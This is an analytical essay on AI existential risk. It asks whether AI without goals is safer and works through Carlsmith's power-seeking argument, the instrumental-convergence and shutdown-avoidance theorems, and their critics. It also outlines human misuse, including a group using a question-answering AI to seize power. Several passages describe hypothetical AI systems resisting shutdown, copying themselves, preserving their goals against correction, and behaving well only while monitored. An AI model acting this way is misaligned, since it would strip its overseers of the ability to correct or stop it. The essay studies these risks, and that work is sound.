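# Whether AI without goals of its own is less dangerous, and how estimates of catastrophe depend on the assumed model of intelligence

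## The question and the terms it uses

Researchers disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, believes it is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both estimates and surveys 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their answers clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent.

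People who hold the tool picture expect advanced AI to resemble other software, which does a job for a user and stops when switched off. People who hold the agent picture expect it to pursue its own goals, some of which may conflict with ours. A person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on which picture they accept, and they often don't say which.

Detailed arguments that goals make AI dangerous are fairly recent. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that goal-seeking AI systems would tend to develop drives such as self-preservation. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into what people now call instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give a capable system reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The same year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky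 objected that such arguments assumed a goal-seeking machine, and proposed "tool" AI as the alternative. He had raised the idea in 2011, after a discussion with the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The shorthand p(doom) probably goes back to a 2009 comment on the internet forum LessWrong. Newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of the risks.

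### Catastrophe, probability and harm

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, including permanent loss of control over that future. This definition follows the philosopher Toby Ord, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also adopts his wording. A war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered, but AI systems permanently holding all power probably would, even if everybody survived.

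A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The outcome, date and conditions vary by speaker. One person may give the probability of extinction by 2100, and another the probability of any irreversible loss of control if somebody builds superhuman AI. Many published figures come from AI researchers, and others come from superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions.

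How much a risk matters depends on its severity as well as its probability. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some consider it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention anyway. The last position makes sense only if risk is judged by expected harm, which is the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its severity.

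Take two imaginary systems, each with a 1% chance of failing. When system A fails, 100 people die. When system B fails, 100 people die in 99 cases out of 100, and in the remaining case all 8 billion do. Counting deaths alone:

- System A: 0.01 × 100 = 1 expected death.
- System B: 0.01 × (0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 8,000,000,000) ≈ 800,000 expected deaths.

An engineer who recorded only how often each system fails would call them equally safe. But the probability of existential catastrophe is zero for A and 1 in 10,000 for B, and that small probability accounts for nearly all the expected harm. The sum probably understates the difference, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Much of the argument about goals concerns severity in this sense, specifically whether a system with a goal is more likely to turn an ordinary failure into one that nobody can stop.

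### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

A system is goal-directed if an observer can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it chooses actions because they lead to certain outcomes. This idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and it doesn't require consciousness or feelings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines it mathematically. The researcher represents the system's decision as a variable in a causal model, chooses a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a score), and works out what behaviour to expect from a system that optimises that function. The better this predicts the system's actual behaviour, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that function. If the utility function is unknown, the method can use a class of candidate functions.

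Four cases show the range.

A thermostat ranks lowest because the rule "heat on below 20 degrees, off above" predicts everything it does, and saying that it "aims" at 20 degrees adds nothing. It goes on heating even if somebody leaves a window open. Carlsmith excludes thermostats from his class of planners, along with forest fires and balls rolling downhill, because nothing in them comes close to planning with a model of the world.

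A text predictor estimates which words are likely to come next, and it may need a rich model of the world to do that well. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that it is still not goal-directed as long as it only models the distribution of human text. Their test is whether a system prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program does, because it favours winning over losing. A pure text predictor has no such preference and is an example of a non-agentic system, meaning a capable system that does not choose its outputs to bring about outcomes in the world.

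A text predictor can easily lose this status. Developers usually go on to train it to follow instructions and to produce answers that people rate highly, and Bengio and colleagues think this training typically makes it goal-directed. Even without it, a user can write a goal into the input and let a surrounding program carry out whatever the predictor produces, step by step, an arrangement known as scaffolding. The output then approximates what a human with that goal would have written. A predictor that writes an excellent business plan is not necessarily planning in Carlsmith's sense, because it may not have chosen the words to promote any objective. But something like planning could happen inside the predictor without being apparent from its outputs.

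The next kind of system is a planner with a single task. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players, uses a model of the board to choose moves that lead to a win. Assuming that it is trying to win predicts those moves very well, but its objective lasts only until the game ends. Carlsmith allows for systems like this, which can be agentic planners once somebody gives them a task but have no ongoing objectives the rest of the time.

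An optimiser with a lasting objective is at the far end. An optimiser is a strongly goal-directed system that searches for the action scoring highest on some objective. For example, one might be told to maximise a company's profits indefinitely, by whatever means it can find. The objective carries over from one task to the next, so anything that affects profits ten years from now, including whether the system is still running, is relevant to its choice today. Most of the early arguments about dangerous AI were about roughly this kind of system.

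Goal-directedness is a separate scale from capability. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) rated several systems for "Property X", a cluster of agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, none to low, although it excels at this task. ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, got low to medium. CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, got medium, and GATO, a single model that performs many kinds of task, got high. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they acknowledge that Property X has neither an agreed definition nor a direct test.

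*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that any behaviour which fits one goal also fits a more finely specified version of it. A program that has won every observed game fits both "win" and "win whenever somebody is watching". Both goals predict the same result for the next observed game, but they can give different predictions for situations that nobody has yet observed, and a forecast of catastrophe is largely about those. The objection therefore seems to me to limit how much confidence past behaviour can support, though it doesn't make the concept useless for prediction.

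### APS systems

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, builds his argument on systems with three properties, which he abbreviates to APS:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy.
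- *Agentic planning.* It has objectives, uses models of how the world works to form plans that serve them, and carries those plans out.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

AlphaGo lacks the last property, strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, and it would use that prediction in its plans.

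He worries that such systems will be misaligned, meaning that they behave in unintended ways because of a problem with their objectives, and that this behaviour will include power-seeking. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep the means of controlling one's environment, including control over people. He splits the argument for catastrophe into six premises, each a step with its own probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these probabilities gave him roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

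Under Carlsmith's definition, an APS system need not contain an explicitly represented objective function or maximise expected utility. Its objectives need not be simple or long-term, and they can change with circumstances. It may plan only some of the time. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself, and a system that can only answer questions may still qualify. In Karnofsky's 2012 summary of the view he was criticising, a machine maximised a utility function, and many later critics have attacked that picture. Showing that future AI will not be a utility maximiser does not refute Carlsmith's argument. A critic would instead have to show that the systems will not plan in pursuit of objectives, or that their planning will not lead them to seek power. Carlsmith does warn that unclear concepts in this area are among the most likely ways for his own argument to mislead.

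### The formula and three questions

The pieces fit into one line of probability theory:

**P(catastrophe) = g × a + (1 − g) × b**

Here g is the probability that the decisive systems are goal-directed, a is the probability of existential catastrophe if they are, and b is the probability if they are not. The decisive systems are those whose behaviour, or whose use by people, determines whether a catastrophe happens. All the quantities must refer to the same outcome and period, and they assume that somebody builds advanced AI. If that is in doubt, the overall risk is the result multiplied by the probability that somebody builds it, plus any risk from weaker AI.

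Suppose, for illustration, that two people agree that a is 20% and b is 2%. If one of them sets g at 90%, the total is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 18.2%. If the other sets g at 10%, the total is 3.8%. Their totals differ by almost a factor of five, even though they agree on how dangerous each kind of AI would be. In general, a change in g moves the total by that change times the difference between a and b, so if a and b were equal, whether AI had goals would not affect the total.

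Goal-directedness comes in degrees, but g requires a cutoff. A cutoff low enough to include a chatbot with light scaffolding raises g but probably lowers a, because it counts many milder systems as goal-directed. One author's estimate of a therefore cannot simply be combined with another's estimate of g. Both a and b cover every route to catastrophe, including deliberate misuse of AI by people. Carlsmith's figure covers only misaligned power-seeking, so it corresponds to part of g × a, not to all of P.

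How someone estimates all three quantities depends on their model of intelligence, which is their view of what intelligence consists of, how it grows, and whether goals and power come with it. Someone who thinks that planning emerges in any sufficiently intelligent system will set g high, while someone who thinks of intelligence as a collection of separate skills may set g low and lower a as well.

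Three questions about AI without goals are easy to run together.

**Is b lower than a?** Answering this means comparing two kinds of AI, without forecasting which kind people will build. Karnofsky thought the answer was clearly yes. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, whereas an agent would calculate the best action and then execute it. Bengio and colleagues reach a similar answer by arguing that loss of control requires intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the range of actions open to a system), so removing any one of them should prevent most forms of it. Neither argument shows that b is zero. Matteucci and colleagues leave systems low in Property X out of their analysis but grant that some could be hazardous, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that people can misuse even a perfectly safe question-answerer.

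**How large is g?** This is a forecast about what developers will build and what their training methods will produce. A person can believe that tools are very safe and still expect catastrophe because they expect everyone to build agents. Karnofsky argued that we should expect tools by default, since practically all software at the time could run as a tool. Some of the people he talked to replied that developers would choose agents to get ahead of their rivals, but even if that is correct, it isn't evidence that tools are dangerous.

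Building a non-agentic system might not lower the total risk, even if b is far below a, because a new system does not automatically replace the agents that others are building. The effect depends on how the system changes g, a and b. If g = 50%, a = 20% and b = 2%, the total is 11%. Bengio and colleagues propose using a non-agentic "Scientist AI" partly as a guardrail that checks agents' actions and blocks harmful ones. If that reduced a to 15% and left g unchanged, the total would fall to 8.5%. They also acknowledge that a user could turn the same system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. If enough people did this to raise g to 60%, and the guardrail brought no benefit, the total would rise to 12.8%.

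## How a goal adds to the danger

Contamination from a nuclear meltdown can be very hard to clean up, but it follows no plan and does not respond to the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith calls such damage passive and puts plane crashes in the same class. If people lose control of a strategically capable system whose objectives conflict with theirs, he expects the damage to be adversarial, because the system would work against their attempts to stop it.

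The distinction mainly affects how severe the damage is. Engineers dealing with a meltdown can fail several times and still succeed, because the problem doesn't adapt to what they try. An adversarial system that predicts a shutdown attempt might copy itself elsewhere beforehand, or behave well until its operators stop watching. Adversarial damage is probably the main reason to think that a malfunctioning AI could fail like system B in the previous section, whose rare worst case killed everybody. It is also the main reason for setting a, the probability of catastrophe if the decisive systems are goal-directed, far above b.

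Ordinary testing may also work less well against an adversary. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers developers who notice a system seeking power and penalise it during training. Seeking power often leads to useful results, which the same training rewards, so the penalty could teach the system to seek power discreetly, or only where nobody is monitoring it.

Some writers support the worry by pointing to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. The argument still needs a reason why a system would come into conflict with us, and intelligence alone doesn't provide one.

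### From a goal to a conflict with people

Instrumental convergence is supposed to be that step. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, we can't assume that a very intelligent system will want what we want. We may still be able to predict some of the means it would use to reach its goal, and Bostrom suggests survival, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, better technology and more resources.

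The argument has four steps. Take the system from the previous section that maximises a company's profits indefinitely.

1. It has a goal: higher profits, this year and in every later year.
2. It has a model of the world that includes itself. It can predict that if somebody switches it off, it will make no more decisions and profits will probably be lower.
3. Some means are useful for almost any goal of this kind. Staying on scores higher than shutdown, and so does having more money, more computing power and fewer restrictions. Nobody has to program in a survival instinct. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".
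4. Those means bring it into conflict with people, who want to be able to switch it off and who need some of the same resources. If their control lowers expected profits, the system has a reason to weaken that control.

The argument can fail after the first step. AlphaGo has a goal but cannot represent its own shutdown, so the second step fails. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The third step fails here because hoarding resources would delay the milk, which makes it irrational. The fourth step fails if the system's goals match ours, since we might be glad to have a machine that protects itself in order to finish work we want done.

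The word "useful" is also somewhat vague. Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that these arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal. The obvious account is that it means raising the probability of achieving the goal, as Bostrom's own wording suggests.

### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed part of this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, to find out whether the worry had a basis beyond people imagining machines to be like themselves. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ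 between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

**POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]**

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get starting from state s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s), the reward for being in s, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An action counts as power-seeking, relative to another, if it leads to states with more POWER on average.

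A small case shows where the tendency comes from. Suppose that a system can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose any of three other outcomes. We know nothing about its values, so we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1 in 4 chance of being the most valuable. Staying on is optimal whenever the most valuable outcome is one of the three that require it:

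**P(staying on is optimal) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4**

With 99 outcomes on that side, the probability would be 99%, and with n outcomes it is n/(n + 1). If each outcome's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average, and the single shutdown outcome is worth 0.5. When future rewards are not discounted, these averages are also the POWER of the two positions.

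This result doesn't depend on random values. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of these assignments, and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements like these when they claim that something holds for "most" reward functions. Their theorems cover much more complicated environments. Roughly, if one option offers everything that another offers, after relabelling the states, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements favour the larger option as favour the smaller one. It follows that, for agents that maximise average reward over the long run, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in the many environments where shutdown is a state the agent can't leave.

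In the small case, the bias towards staying on comes from the later choice more than from survival itself. If staying on led to one of the three outcomes by chance, the system would compare the value of shutdown with the average value of those three. For a symmetric distribution such as the uniform one, each option would be better half the time, and the bias would vanish.

Seeking power in this formal sense isn't always optimal either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route can lead to any of three final outcomes and another can lead to only two of those three. The first route gives the agent more power, but under random rewards the second is optimal two times in three, because it reaches the two shared outcomes sooner.

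They acknowledge that the theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also acknowledge that designers don't pick reward functions at random, although it may be hard to specify one that avoids the problem. Their claim that agents would go on to accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture extrapolated from the theorems.

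### Decision rules that do not maximise

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation, which matters because real systems don't optimise perfectly. They replace optimality with a property called retargetability. A decision rule has parameters, such as the values it attaches to outcomes. The rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever its parameters lead it to favour A, some rearrangement of them makes it favour B. If there are n distinct ways to do this for every setting that favours A, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. For the shutdown case n is 3, which gives the same three-quarters as before.

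Their running example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli compare several rules across all six:

- A maximiser survives in four of the six.
- A minimiser, which picks the worst outcome by its own values, also survives in four.
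- A "Boltzmann-rational" rule, which makes better outcomes exponentially more likely, survives with a probability of at least 99.3% in four cases and 0.7% in the other two.
- A satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3. It survives for certain in two cases and half the time in the other four.

A system following any of these rules survives two-thirds of the time on average, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The same is true of a system that ignores the outcomes' values and picks one of the three at random. So making a system less ambitious, by having it accept any good enough result, does not remove the tendency to survive.

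The random rule has no preferences, but it can still steer towards an outcome. Turner and Tadepalli's version picks a *final outcome* at random and then finds a way to get there, which they compare to driving to a random destination. A system that chose each action at random would be more like a driver turning the steering wheel at random. Given two buttons, one of which shut it down, it would stay on half the time, however many outcomes staying on made possible. The result therefore requires a system that can steer towards whichever outcome its settings pick out, but that system doesn't have to maximise anything.

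Changing an algorithm's rewards can steer it toward a new goal only if it is competent enough to reach that goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with deadly traps and few rewards, the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards for the items it collects can retarget it to the rest of the game. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores well and is probably highly retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people value methods that can train a system for many different tasks. On this view, the mathematics of today's tasks already favors self-preservation, and weak agents are harmless because they cannot find the actions that would preserve them.

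Whether the result applies to a system that isn't an optimiser depends on how the system makes decisions. It covers a satisficing planner but doesn't obviously cover a pure text predictor, which is non-agentic. Turner and Tadepalli also exclude decision rules that do the same thing regardless of their settings, and they are less concerned about rules that can be retargeted only from one immediate action to another. Applying the result to a trained system also requires assuming that different reward functions would train different internal goals into it, which they label as speculation.

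### How much power, and at what cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but doubts that catastrophe follows from this. He separates three claims: that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Only the last claim supports a high estimate of a, and he thinks the usual arguments establish something much weaker.

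He illustrates the gap with his own case. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy every competitor, since it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

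These comparisons show that an agent can want power without being willing to do anything to get it. They don't show that AI systems will have the values that restrain people and states, so the dispute depends on how badly misaligned the systems are likely to be. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but would threaten nobody. The argument requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. He doubts that ordinary training errors will produce misalignment that severe, partly because language models understand human morality quite well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. That is fairly weak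 evidence, because a system can understand why something is wrong without being motivated to avoid it and, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that wanted to disempower us would gain nothing by telling us.

He has three further objections to the theorems. One is that they address the wrong step. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why a system already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try in the first place. This seems right about full disempowerment. But a system that resists shutdown is in conflict with its operators whatever it originally wanted, and the theorems don't establish how far that conflict would escalate.

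Another thought experiment objects to the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, each of them a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the environment, so by the same counting argument most agents should enter it and stay. In the small case above, if Dreamland had 100 separate outcomes, the agent would choose it over the three outcomes outside with a probability of 100/103, or about 97%. Either this is an easy solution to the shutdown problem, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much alike and value them alike. If it valued them identically, Dreamland would count as one outcome and the probability would fall back to 25%. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, but it undermines the counting argument. The three-quarters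 figure depends on treating the outcomes of staying on as three independent prospects, and the mathematics doesn't determine how many separate prospects the real world contains.

His last objection is that a system acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. If developers succeed in training a system to value shutdown, the fact that most permutations of its values would have made it resist does not affect its behaviour. The natural reply is that the developers were lucky, and that slightly different training could have produced one of the other permutations. Whether that is true depends on which values training methods tend to produce, and we cannot learn that by counting permutations.

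Gallow concedes more to the argument but still finds the convergence weak. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we sample at random from all possible desires, and asks which acts would be rational for her. He assumes she may care about every detail of what happens, including how she achieves her goals. If she most wants to calculate the digits of π, for instance, she may prefer not to interrupt the calculation to take over the world.

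He proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one to the other, even if only one of them gains resources. With three or more acts, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others. In one of his illustrations, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, and the act that leaves least to chance has the highest. He also proves that in a decision between n acts, Sia has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing each one, which is 25% when there are three acts.

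Across sequences of decisions, Gallow finds two more biases, one towards preserving the system's desires and one towards acts that give it more choices later. The second agrees with Turner and colleagues' result. His result for one-off decisions doesn't contradict theirs, since staying on was the better option three times in four in the small case only because the system had another choice to make afterwards. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement, and he concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's pessimism only weakly.

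Some people have replied to Gallow that gaining power would have only small downsides for a superintelligence, so it would seek power even when we wouldn't bother. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. A more serious limitation is his assumption, adopted for the sake of argument, that desires are sampled at random. Developers train systems for particular tasks, often on records of human behaviour, and the resulting desires could favour power more or less than random ones do.

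*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the convergence thesis. It concedes that in many situations no relevant measure of power ranks an agent's options, so the thesis predicts nothing about what the agent will do. The thesis becomes more predictive when agents have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the disagreement fairly well. We may learn little from the theorems and Gallow's results about an AI system choosing between two everyday options, and rather more about one that could remove every constraint on it at once. This leaves open whether any system will be in that position.

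### Whether agents keep their goals

Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list, and it matters because developers who find a bad goal will want to change it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose a system wants to make paperclips on Monday and switches to wanting staples on Tuesday. On Monday it takes suitable steps to make paperclips, and on Tuesday it no longer has that goal and makes staples instead, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has at the time.

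In a reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter suggested that developers may well build systems that protect their own preferences. Such a system would use its current values to score every future state of the world. If it valued paperclips, it would predict that switching its goal to staples would mean fewer paperclips for the rest of time, and so it would give the switch a low score. The commenter thought developers were likely to build such systems because humans roughly work this way, and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't.

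Both sides could be correct, because a particular agent may protect its goals as a result of how it evaluates the future, even if rationality doesn't require it to. The bias towards desire preservation that Gallow finds partly supports the commenter, although Gallow also describes an agent that best achieves its present goal by letting that goal change. If the timing problem applies to real systems, misaligned systems are easier to correct and *a* is lower, but the arguments about survival and resources remain.

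### Whether agents become maximisers

Coherence arguments are meant to show that capable agents will end up as maximisers even if they don't begin that way. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and pay a penny for each trade it likes. A trader could then take three pennies from it in three trades and leave it with the fruit it started with. According to these arguments, an agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it maximises expected utility. Losses count against an agent in training and competition, so both should push agents towards maximising.

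The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked this reasoning in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). The theorems people cite, such as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, show that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They don't show that an agent which breaks an axiom will lose anything. That takes a further argument for each axiom, and Thornley thinks the argument fails for completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

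Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no settled preference between either of them and B. It might trade A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse A− after giving up A. Its preferences are still incomplete, but nobody can exploit it in this way.

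Thornley's objection removes one reason to expect that moderately goal-directed systems will turn into optimisers. It doesn't make the moderate systems safe, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still prefer staying on to being shut down, and plan accordingly. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on agents being maximisers, but Thorstad notes that other arguments assume artificial agents are well modelled as maximisers in the step from "power would be useful" to "agents will pursue it". Those arguments are more vulnerable to Thornley's objection.

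### How strong the goal has to be

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, raises a related objection in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). Grace doubts that the kind of goal-directedness people expect AI to have is the kind they expect to be dangerous. They expect AI to be goal-directed because such systems are economically useful, because training may produce them, or because of coherence arguments. The argument for danger, however, concerns utility maximisers, which have a reason to control anything that could affect their goal. Economic pressure might instead favour systems that make plans and work towards goals without maximising anything.

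She imagines AI systems that trade stocks, direct traffic or try to make Walmart profitable. The Walmart system forecasts the market and plans ahead, but it behaves like a person doing that job. It doesn't try to take control of the world for Walmart's sake, because its designers didn't build it to behave that way. A forecaster who estimates g from systems like this and a from arguments about maximisers uses two different cutoffs for goal-directedness.

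The retargetability result partly answers Grace, since it shows that a tendency to keep options open does not depend on maximising, but keeping options open is much less extreme than taking over. A planner in Carlsmith's sense could also seek damaging amounts of power without being a maximiser, if its objectives outweighed whatever restrained it. Grace's Walmart system is safe if its restraint holds in situations its designers didn't foresee, and she and Carlsmith differ mainly on how confident we can be that it will.

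The versions of the argument therefore require different strengths of goal-directedness:

| Version of the argument | Goal-directedness it requires | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's informal argument, in the form that ends with unlimited resource acquisition | Very strong: an optimiser with a lasting, open-ended objective | Conflict with people over control and resources |
| Turner and colleagues' theorems | Very strong in the mathematics: an optimal policy | Avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, for most rearrangements of reward |
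| Turner and Tadepalli's extension | Weak to moderate: the ability to steer towards whichever outcome the settings pick out | The same tendency, without maximisation |
| Coherence arguments | Weak at the start: preferences, and pressure to avoid sure losses | A move towards maximising, if Thornley is wrong |
| Carlsmith's argument | Moderate: planning with strategic awareness, at least some of the time | Power-seeking, if the system's objectives are misaligned in the relevant way |
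| Thorstad's third claim, which catastrophe requires | Moderate or strong, with objectives that outweigh any concern for people | Permanent disempowerment, if the system is also capable enough to succeed |

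## How AI without goals of its own can still cause catastrophe

The probability of existential catastrophe if the decisive AI systems are not goal-directed, b, might seem small because such systems have no reason to resist shutdown, gather resources, hide their faults or prevent repairs. Carlsmith also expects harm from systems that don't seek power to be easier to notice, contain and correct.

This reasoning mainly concerns harm that a system causes by itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and the systemic risks that emerge when AI becomes part of economies and political systems. Taking goals out of AI would remove most misalignment, but people could still misuse the systems, and institutions could still come to depend on them.

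Grey and Segerie also distinguish existential risks from catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow for recovery. The Black Death, for example, killed a third of Europe, which later recovered. So a route to disaster can add a lot to expected harm but very little to b, and the worst harm it is likely to cause matters as much as its probability.

*AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* gives a reason to think that b is above zero without assuming anything about agency. Every powerful institution so far has needed people as components. A court could not serve a summons without its staff, and Google's search engine would fail without people to maintain its software and power supply. AI may allow powerful systems that need no people, and engineers could then improve every part of them by trial and error, which they have never been able to do with human minds.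 Whoever controls these systems would gain power within years or decades, even if they lost it later. Existential risk has grown over the past few thousand years as humanity has become far more powerful, so by default we should expect another rapid gain in power to increase that risk again.

The post accepts that some gains in power reduce risk. Its historical evidence also comes from one trend in one species, and a few weapons technologies may account for much of that trend. The argument supports a positive value of b, but the size of b depends on how particular catastrophes would happen.

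### People using a capable tool

An AI system might only answer questions but be far better than any human at biology, hacking and persuasion. A small group inside an intelligence agency could use it to try to take over their own country and then others.

1. The group chooses the goal, which the system does not share or even represent.
2. It asks for methods, such as flaws in a rival's communications software or the messages most likely to win over a particular general.
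3. Its members decide when to act, when to wait, and what to do if somebody becomes suspicious.
4. They hide the project and spend what they gain on more computing power and more copies of the system.
5. Eventually nobody else is strong enough to remove them.

The system has only the first of Carlsmith's three APS properties, advanced capability. The people supply the planning and the strategic awareness. The case belongs in b because the AI itself is not goal-directed. The people and the machine together could reasonably be described as an APS system, which would make this a form of the familiar danger, and the instrumental reasons for seeking power apply to people as well.

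Deliberate misuse also requires different remedies. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the right objectives, or to make them do what their users intend. But a tool that did exactly what its users intended would also help users who intend harm. Stopping them requires controls on who can use the system, police work, and laws that apply to people.

Carlsmith's claim is weak here because human adversaries can resist even if their tool does not. They can conceal what they are doing and change their plans when a government responds. But they also have to recruit, pay and talk to each other, and investigators have a lot of experience with conspiracies. One person can direct only a limited number of systems at a time, whereas autonomous agents can work without waiting for instructions. A takeover by people using a tool is therefore probably easier to detect and stop than one by an equally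 capable agent.

A pure question-answerer can help a group seize power, but it does much less to help the group keep power without other people's cooperation. Governing a large country takes soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. The group could replace them with machines that carry out standing orders for years, but such machines would be goal-directed by most definitions, so the case would move from b to g × a.

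Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that collapsed after 200 years would not qualify, however cruel it was. A seizure of power could therefore be an existential catastrophe, but only if the regime outlasts its founders and survives every later attempt to overthrow it.

A group that released a lethal and highly contagious pathogen would not have to direct what happened next, because the pathogen would spread by itself. Nuclear weapons have no goals either, yet they can threaten civilisation once people include them in their plans. An AI system could be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it could help with many kinds of attack and would cost almost nothing to copy, whereas a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants.

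The group would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to turn the design into a weapon. The pathogen would cause extinction only if it reached and killed nearly everybody, including people on remote islands. That is possible in principle, but a death toll in the millions or billions, with enough survivors to rebuild, seems much more likely. Grey and Segerie cite earlier work that found irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely improbable.

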